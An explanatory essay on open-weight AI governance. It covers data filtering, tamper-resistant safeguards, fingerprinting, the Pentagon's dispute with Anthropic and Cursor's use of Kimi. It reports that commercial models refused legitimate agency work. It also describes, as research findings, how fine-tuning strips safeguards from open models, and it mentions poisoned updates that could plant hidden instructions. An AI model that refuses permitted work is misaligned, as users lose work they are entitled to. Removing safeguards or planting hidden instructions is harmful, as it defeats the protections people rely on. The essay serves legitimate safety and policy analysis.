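The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Many of the original questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, against 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test they scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. On this harder test the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had not noticeably reduced their general knowledge.

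O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering stayed effective for up to 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those added safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject.

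Filtering training data more finely can have a larger effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

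Filtering out medical knowledge also made the model less useful. The filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, so doctors and patients would have little use for it, and it lost a little of its general biology knowledge as well.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that filtering did little for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

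Filtering also seems to work only on precise knowledge. Earlier researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove, whereas insulting people or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A filtered model can also use information the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract before the question, their filtered models answered well.

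### Making a model resist retraining

Filtering has to happen before training, which is expensive to repeat. A developer with a finished model can instead try to make the forbidden skill hard to add back. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known method of this type.

They began by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. Then they repeatedly played the opponent: they briefly trained the model towards the forbidden skill, measured how much of it came back, and adjusted the original weights so that the next attempt would recover less. In simplified form, they minimised

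a × (forbidden skill after simulated retraining) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The second term is necessary because there is a trivial way to satisfy the first. A developer could overwrite the weights with random numbers, and the model would then be safe from tampering and useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested their safeguards against up to 26 simulated attackers and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps.

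Independent tests have been much less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had built-in defences. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). To exclude models that tampering had broken, they counted an attempt only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar results.

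Llama with TAR did somewhat better than Llama without it, with a worst score 0.12 lower (lower is better). But TAR cut the model's general-knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone tampered with the model, so few people would choose to run it.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Two of the defences did better against deliberately weak tampering after the researchers tuned them for it. In the best case, the harmfulness score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, neither defence brought any model's score below 0.82. Current defences may therefore stop a casual user, or an accident during ordinary fine-tuning, but not someone who keeps trying.

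There may be a mathematical reason for this. Many of the defences work by slowing learning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a method that provably does so, but they also showed that an opponent who knows enough can restore fast learning against a broad class of such methods, including their own. Doing this requires a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that future defences will have to work on some other principle.

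Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, but independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps. Determined users have weakened many safeguards of this kind, and thousands of text models altered to remove their original safeguards are available for download. Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation of open-weight models and found no mention of training to resist tampering.

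Bengio and colleagues say that a key gap in the evidence is how well all these techniques work in the real world. They report one encouraging case, in which OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before releasing it and said that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But this is better evidence of how capable the model was than of how well any safeguard held.

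### Recognising a model inside another product

A fingerprint helps a developer prove that a product came from its model, but doesn't restrict the model. Before publishing the weights, the developer chooses some secret questions, assigns each an answer that other models are unlikely to give, and trains the model on these pairs. If it later suspects that a company is selling the model under another name, it asks the company's product the secret questions and compares the answers with the assigned ones.

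A few matches can be strong evidence. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving the secret answer to each question, and the questions were independent, it would match five out of five once in ten billion tests. The developer may have to reveal a question to convince anyone else, so it needs a good supply of them, and adding many without harming the model is itself difficult.

Fingerprints can also help developers get paid. Sentient, a company that promotes community-owned AI, proposed a format called OML (open, monetizable and loyal), in which anyone can download a model but its owner keeps a claim on its use. A fingerprint can help the owner find hosts that don't pay.

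Other methods examine the weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and techniques for reconstructing a model's ancestry from its weights alone. These could fill in the missing labels on public repositories and correct the mistaken ones. But they require a copy of the suspect model's weights, which a company selling a service has no reason to provide.

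*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) says that someone can defeat ancestry tests and marks in the weights with some effort, but that both make anonymous misuse harder. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation and Z.AI makes the GLM models, so this is partly a developer's own view of what it can do after a release.

Fingerprints are most useful against companies with public products. Outsiders discovered Moonshot's Kimi in Cursor's Composer 2, for instance, which anyone could subscribe to. If a ministry runs a model on an internal network, the developer can't query it. Even a perfect match doesn't stop anyone from using the model, and legal action depends on whether the developer has a claim that a court will enforce.

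### One file for every user

Concordia AI and Z.AI divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with money and computing power comparable to the original developer's. A release reaches all four at once, "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others".

A limit built into the weights applies to a dissident as much as to a ministry, because the model computes its output from text alone, and the text doesn't establish who typed it or on whose orders. A developer who removes a skill to keep it from the police also removes it for the people the police are watching, who are less able than the police to restore it.

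Research on tamper resistance mostly excludes the richest users. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an opponent with limited computing power who won't spend a large share of what the original training cost, because anyone willing to spend that much could train a new model without safeguards. This assumption is sensible for research on criminals and small groups, but it means that even a perfect defence of this kind would not cover a state or a large company that can train its own model.

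### What removal costs a group and a ministry

Almost anyone can currently afford the computing power needed to retrain a model. The 10,000-step runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that comes to roughly $100. Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training data. They used an existing collection of documents, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the collection and its tests. Someone who had to produce comparable material might spend a similar amount.

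For a hypothetical citizens' group with $100,000 a year, spending $200,000 to remove a model's limits would take two years' income. A ministry with $1 billion a year would need less than two hours' income. If a better defence made removal ten times as expensive, the group would need twenty years' income and the ministry less than a day's. Each improvement in the defence therefore excludes more small users long before the expense matters to the ministry.

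Even this comparison probably overstates how well the defence works, because a ministry may already own the data. Filtered models can use documents supplied with a question, so a ministry might not need to retrain the model.

Small users do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a professional team can do it and publish the altered model for anyone to download. This narrows the gap between the group and the ministry, but it also gives the altered model to the criminals the safeguards were meant to stop.

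### Skills that citizens and censors share

The best results concern knowledge that few people need, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. But a repressive state would mostly want a language model for ordinary office work.

| Skill | A citizen's use | A state's use |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Reading an official letter in a foreign language | Reading a minority's private messages |
| Analysing documents | Searching leaked accounts for fraud | Searching seized phones for names |
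| Planning | Organising a march | Deciding where to block it |
| Summarising | Following a long parliamentary debate | Following what thousands of critics write |

No filter can remove the uses in the right-hand column and leave those in the middle one, because both depend on the same skill. The training data has no separate set of documents that teaches translation for censors. To remove the skill, a developer would have to cut so much ordinary text that the model would be of little use to anyone.

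Anthropic acknowledges a milder version of this problem in its research on removing knowledge. It warns that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Casper and colleagues mention computer security, where attack and defence require much of the same expertise. Translation and planning are even harder to separate because they are part of what people mean by general ability.

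A developer could instead train the model to refuse work that looks like surveillance. But filtering doesn't reliably control behaviour such as refusal, and *TamperBench* shows that refusals survive retraining poorly. Refusals also depend on the wording of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. For example, a historian might ask for a list of everyone named in a set of messages.

Filtering may still indirectly help a developer who wants to spread power. One of the strongest reasons for keeping weights private is that a capable model might help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer can durably remove that knowledge, it can publish the model with less danger and give individuals everything else the model can do. The ministry gains those capabilities too, so filtering answers the objection that open models arm terrorists but not the objection that they strengthen states.

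### Different capabilities for different users

Researchers have come closest to selecting users by storing sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small blocks to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. When training on virology text, they updated the virology block more often than the general weights, which they sometimes froze altogether. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ended up in that block, and deleting the block removed it.

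The researchers tested a model with 800 million weights and four such subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Five configurations of the model performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data. The removed knowledge was also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as it was in the filtered models. Four blocks allow sixteen combinations, so a developer could in principle offer sixteen levels of access after training once. The method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not tried it at the scale of its leading models. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks.

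With this method, a developer could publish the general model and give the virology block only to approved laboratories. The developer would then decide who deserves which knowledge, a role that many open-weight developers set out to abolish. A health ministry or a large company would probably gain approval more easily than an unregistered group of activists. Anyone who receives the block can copy it like any other file.

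Casper and colleagues describe other ways to keep some control, such as running part of the model on the developer's machines or tying it to particular hardware. They don't count these as open-weight releases, because users can't run the whole model independently. The same is true of training schemes in which nobody ever holds all the weights. Each of these arrangements can exclude a ministry, but only through controls that could exclude any user.

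Z.AI temporarily selected who could use GLM-5.3 when it released the model in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let approved security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay could help defenders prepare for a model with strong hacking skills, but it also gave selected organisations access before individuals.

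## What happened when armies and governments wanted a model

Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's Llama without asking, and Meta could do little except object. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to lift its last limits on Claude, and Anthropic refused. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of how much a developer can achieve by objecting when it controls the weights, as Anthropic does, and when it has released them, as Meta did.

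### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described in a paper ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer commanders' questions. They also hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Reuters reporters Pomfret and Pang brought the paper to wider attention that autumn in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

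They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of text fragments that go into most large models. But those trillions are for the original training, which Meta had already paid for, and fine-tuning needs far less. 100,000 records could teach a model military vocabulary and the expected form of an answer, but would probably not make a small model much better at reasoning.

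The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether any unit had used ChatBIT. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities or computing power. The following week, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the Chinese army "already had a Llama-derived model deployed". The evidence supports research and an intention to use the results, but not deployment.

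Reports also differ on which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama in that month and Llama 2 in July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* names Llama-13B, which would fit the first version. The difference affects which terms the researchers broke, because Meta released the first Llama under a separate licence for non-commercial research. But Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

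Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China also wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies. The United States considers the company, an aircraft maker, tied to the Chinese military. Another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of data for the police and help them make decisions. Meta would find it harder to show that the police use broke its rules than that the jamming work did, because Llama 2's policy forbids collecting personal information without consent only where the law requires consent.

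Within days of the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use for the US armed forces and their contractors. The Foundation for American Innovation observed that this permission came at least five months after the Chinese researchers had built their model. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than the Chinese army, because the contractors' lawyers read licences.

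The Chinese army may not have gained much. The foundation did not consider the 13-billion-weight model very powerful, and it noted that DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already rivalled a much larger Llama model on most tests. If Meta had never published Llama, the researchers could soon have started from a Chinese model. They can now choose from many such models, including DeepSeek's R1 and most Qwen models, whose permissive licences don't forbid military use.

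Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, which studies China, called the papers the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to use open models. Outsiders had this evidence only because the researchers published it. A military unit that adapts R1 on its own servers has no reason to publish its work, and it violates no terms of use that a journalist could expose.

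### Claude on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to develop prototypes for military use. Anthropic was ahead of the others because it had a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company that already handled classified work. Claude was the only one of the four companies' models on the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

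Anthropic keeps its weights private, but it had given up most of a host's usual controls over the military version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see what the military typed. A monitoring program scored requests for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

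Anthropic's usage policy for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without human control. These prohibitions were "a purely contractual limit", in Lin's words, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

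Anthropic could see little more of the military's daily use of Claude than a developer can see of how people use a downloaded model. Its advantage over Meta was that the companies running Claude for the military had agreed to the terms, and that the military needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the next version.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

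Anthropic's Amodei argued that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. Under American law, the government can buy commercial data about its citizens and analyse it with AI. "It was just never useful before the era of AI," he said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*.

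The talks broke down over commercial data on Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted permission to process unclassified data of this kind, including locations and browsing histories. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return it wanted a binding guarantee that the commercial data would stay off limits, and the Pentagon refused. Analyzing such data is also the kind of work in which having many chips helps most.

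The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Michael said he had found dozens of restrictions in AI contracts covering commands responsible for Iran, China and South America. One prevented staff from planning an operation that might lead to explosions. He feared that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if the terms were breached, iTnews reported in *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He also said no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

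The evidence for these fears was mixed. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction, a condition that a commander could reasonably reject. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the government later dropped its claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model. Pentagon officials also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the January raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied raising concerns, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

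On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. As Lin pointed out, these threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

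Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused in public on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March, under two laws.

OpenAI signed its own agreement on 27 February and accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". It also announced limits on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. The Decoder points out that the weapons limit applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and that the Pentagon's policy requires only an "appropriate" level of human judgement, without defining it. In The Decoder's view, the Pentagon would have had far fewer options if the leading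 companies had refused together.

In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets and other battlefield intelligence, after thousands of its employees protested. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir then took over the work. A company that keeps its product out of a project can't stop the project if a competitor is willing to take its place.

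### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled in California that one designation was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond before designating it. She also read the statute behind that designation as aimed at covert sabotage, and found that it did not cover a company arguing openly over its contract. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

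The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this doesn't require malice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

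Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Both rulings remained in force in November. Under them, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but it can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Other agencies can still buy Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,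 judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court's reasoning could cover almost any AI supplier, including the companies that replaced Anthropic, because every developer trains its model and could change the next one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone.

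Supporters of the Pentagon reply that an army needs more certainty from a supplier it depends on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a product that missions depend on. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to forbid other companies to work with its former supplier.

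### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and top secret networks "for lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had clearance to operate there (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*).

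Michael told CNBC that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon on its terms. The department had therefore signed up makers of closed models, infrastructure companies and suppliers of open-source AI. He described open source as a new "effort here at the department".

NVIDIA and Reflection AI were the two open-model suppliers. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open models for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and that the military can inspect these models and modify them for its own purposes. Reflection AI, a start-up that NVIDIA had backed, had not yet released a model, so the Pentagon was committing to an open-model supplier before it could test the product.

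Much of what the military wants from these models is ordinary office work, and a developer can't filter out the skills it requires. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that AI could greatly speed up filling in forms and formatting talking points.

Several of the companies said the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon answered that such uses would be illegal and asked the companies to trust its oversight. But Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon was largely about surveillance that is legal, so a promise to obey the law doesn't resolve it.

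### A request for few refusals

A model may refuse a task even when the user has permission for it. In September 2026 The Intercept published contract records it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

One contract document required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for the Pentagon's national security work. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed a separate document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI accepted a version of that contract. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates" and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears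 in no active contract with the company.

A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the final, signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version. Neither side has released the complete agreement. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading on "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The records are therefore strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but only weak evidence that OpenAI promised to provide it.

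Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. A milder reading is possible, because the safeguards in commercial models also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic helped the agency get a version suited to its mission. An army unit that defends against chemical weapons would have similar trouble with a model that won't discuss them. Loosening the safeguards for that unit would also remove an obstacle for an officer who wanted a list of protesters.

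The Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for this change because OpenAI controls the model's training. An army with open weights could make the change itself by retraining the model. It would not need to negotiate with the developer, and there might be no contract clause for a journalist to find.

### What an army still needs from a developer

An army depends on the model's developer in some respects but not others, whether it downloads an open model or buys Claude.

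| What the army wants | Claude on a classified network | A downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A first copy | Anthropic has to agree to supply it | Anyone who has the file can supply it |
| A copy that keeps working | Anthropic can't switch it off | The developer can't switch it off |
| Secrecy about its requests | Anthropic can't see them | The developer can't see them |
| Fewer refusals | Anthropic has to change the model | The army can retrain it |
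| A use the terms forbid | Anthropic can sue or end the contract | The developer can object, and perhaps sue |
| A newer model | Anthropic has to agree to supply it | The developer has to publish it |

Anthropic's refusal worked in a narrow sense. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic had refused, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Meta can't keep Llama from being used for tasks it objects to. Private weights therefore give a developer a clear advantage in keeping its own work out of mass surveillance, but they help prevent mass surveillance itself only while the government can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

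The refusal was also expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a small developer could hardly have taken the same risk.

The appeals court's reasoning gives governments grounds to prefer open weights. If a developer's ability to influence a model is a security risk, the safest model is one the developer can no longer influence and the army can alter.

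But publishing a model does not remove any influence the developer had on it before release. Anyone who could plant a hidden instruction in Claude Gov before delivery could plant one in an open model before it is published. After losing its argument about remote access, the government told Lin that its real concern was a poisoned update. An army faces the same danger when it downloads a new open model, and in both cases its main defence is to test the model before using it.

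Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, says that open source improves security. But the Foundation for American Innovation argues that open models are safer only as far as people can examine their code and training data for hidden flaws, and many developers publish neither in full. An army can retrain an open model, but without that information it may not know which flaws to correct.

### How hard Claude was to replace

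The Pentagon found Claude difficult to give up, which gave Anthropic leverage it would not have had if an army could download an equivalent. Before the break, a senior official admitted that a quick replacement would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the technology, that American forces were still using Claude in the war against Iran in early March.

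On 5 March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, and they cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. Some of this difficulty came from having to rebuild software around a different model, and an open model would not have avoided that work.

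The government also kept seeking Anthropic's newest technology. In April, while the government defended the blacklisting in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael had told Anthropic on 4 March, two days after calling it an unacceptable threat, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. A developer with a model that no one else can match keeps some bargaining power even after a government punishes it.

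Open-weight models played only a small part in the Pentagon's response. OpenAI, another closed developer, was the first replacement, and most of the companies in the May agreements supplied closed models or infrastructure. Michael said he wanted a variety of suppliers, but never said that open weights were better than closed ones. The evidence that governments prefer downloadable models is limited to a few contracts and a plausible motive. Governments would have more reason to prefer them if open models caught up with closed ones, or if more closed developers refused military work.

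The military would still depend on private companies if it used open-weight models, because it would run them on machines from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the software through which the military uses AI to plan strikes, even though taxpayers paid for its development. Any of these companies could try to impose its own conditions, whoever made the model.

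Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, starting with its data. They argue that this would restore democratic control over decisions that private companies now influence. It would also leave fewer outsiders who could refuse to help. A government with its own engineers, data and computers could use an open model for anything the law allows. Protection against domestic surveillance would then depend on legislators closing the legal gap Amodei described and on courts enforcing the change.

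## Who profits from released models: a commercial case and market measurements

Companies can build on an open-weight model as freely as armies can, and some don't mention it. In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. The company didn't say in its announcement that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Five months later SpaceX bought the start-up for $60 billion.

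### How the origin came out

Cursor sends each request from a user's computer to a server that runs the model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn read these requests by routing them through a program on their own machine. The model's internal name in the request contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", meaning Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Fynn discovered this within hours of Composer 2's launch, and the post about it drew 2.6 million views. Skila AI reports that Moonshot's head of pre-training, Yulun Du, then checked how Composer 2 splits text into fragments and found that it matched Kimi K2.5 exactly.

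Fynn was lucky. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed the connection the same day. He said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining only, but most accounts describe it as a share of all the compute. The Decoder also reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

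Cursor did substantial additional training on Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on their knowledge of code and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It trained the model further on text that was mostly code, then had it practise programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. On Cursor's in-house test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5.

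Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the compute used to train Cursor's model, but it may have contributed more than a quarter of the value. Without it, Cursor would have had to pay for that compute too, and would have needed people who knew how to train a large model from scratch. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't mention Kimi because doing so would have meant conceding that it couldn't build such a model itself.

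### Licence, contract and publicity

Kimi K2.5 comes under the MIT licence with one added condition, which the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes in full. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

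Cursor had just over a million daily users, so it was probably far below the first threshold, but it probably passed the second. Its roughly 50,000 business customers would have brought in $20 million a month if they paid an average of $400 each, not counting individual subscribers.

Even so, Cursor may not have breached anything. In a statement on 20 March that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". If the partnership agreement replaced the public licence, Cursor might not have had to display any attribution. Moonshot's statement didn't mention the attribution condition, and VentureBeat still doubted that Cursor had originally met it.

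Sanger responded to the publicity within days by promising to name the base next time, and Cursor did so. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website, Rush thanked the team behind Kimi K2.5. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, says that the next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base. Both acknowledgements are on web pages, but the licence requires the name to appear in the product itself.

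The pressure worked because Cursor sells to programmers. Some of them can inspect its traffic and many care where a model comes from, whereas an interior ministry that runs Kimi has no such customers.

The licence played a smaller part. It gave critics a specific rule to cite, but nobody had sued over the missing credit by the end of March. Moonshot had little reason to sue, because Kimi's use in a well-known American product had just shown that it was good enough to build on, and a lawsuit would have spoiled that publicity.

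Contracts give a supplier much more power when it keeps its weights. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Moonshot could have ended its partnership with Cursor, but it could not have cut off access to its model, because Cursor could have run the same weights on other machines. Moonshot would have been left to argue about the licence.

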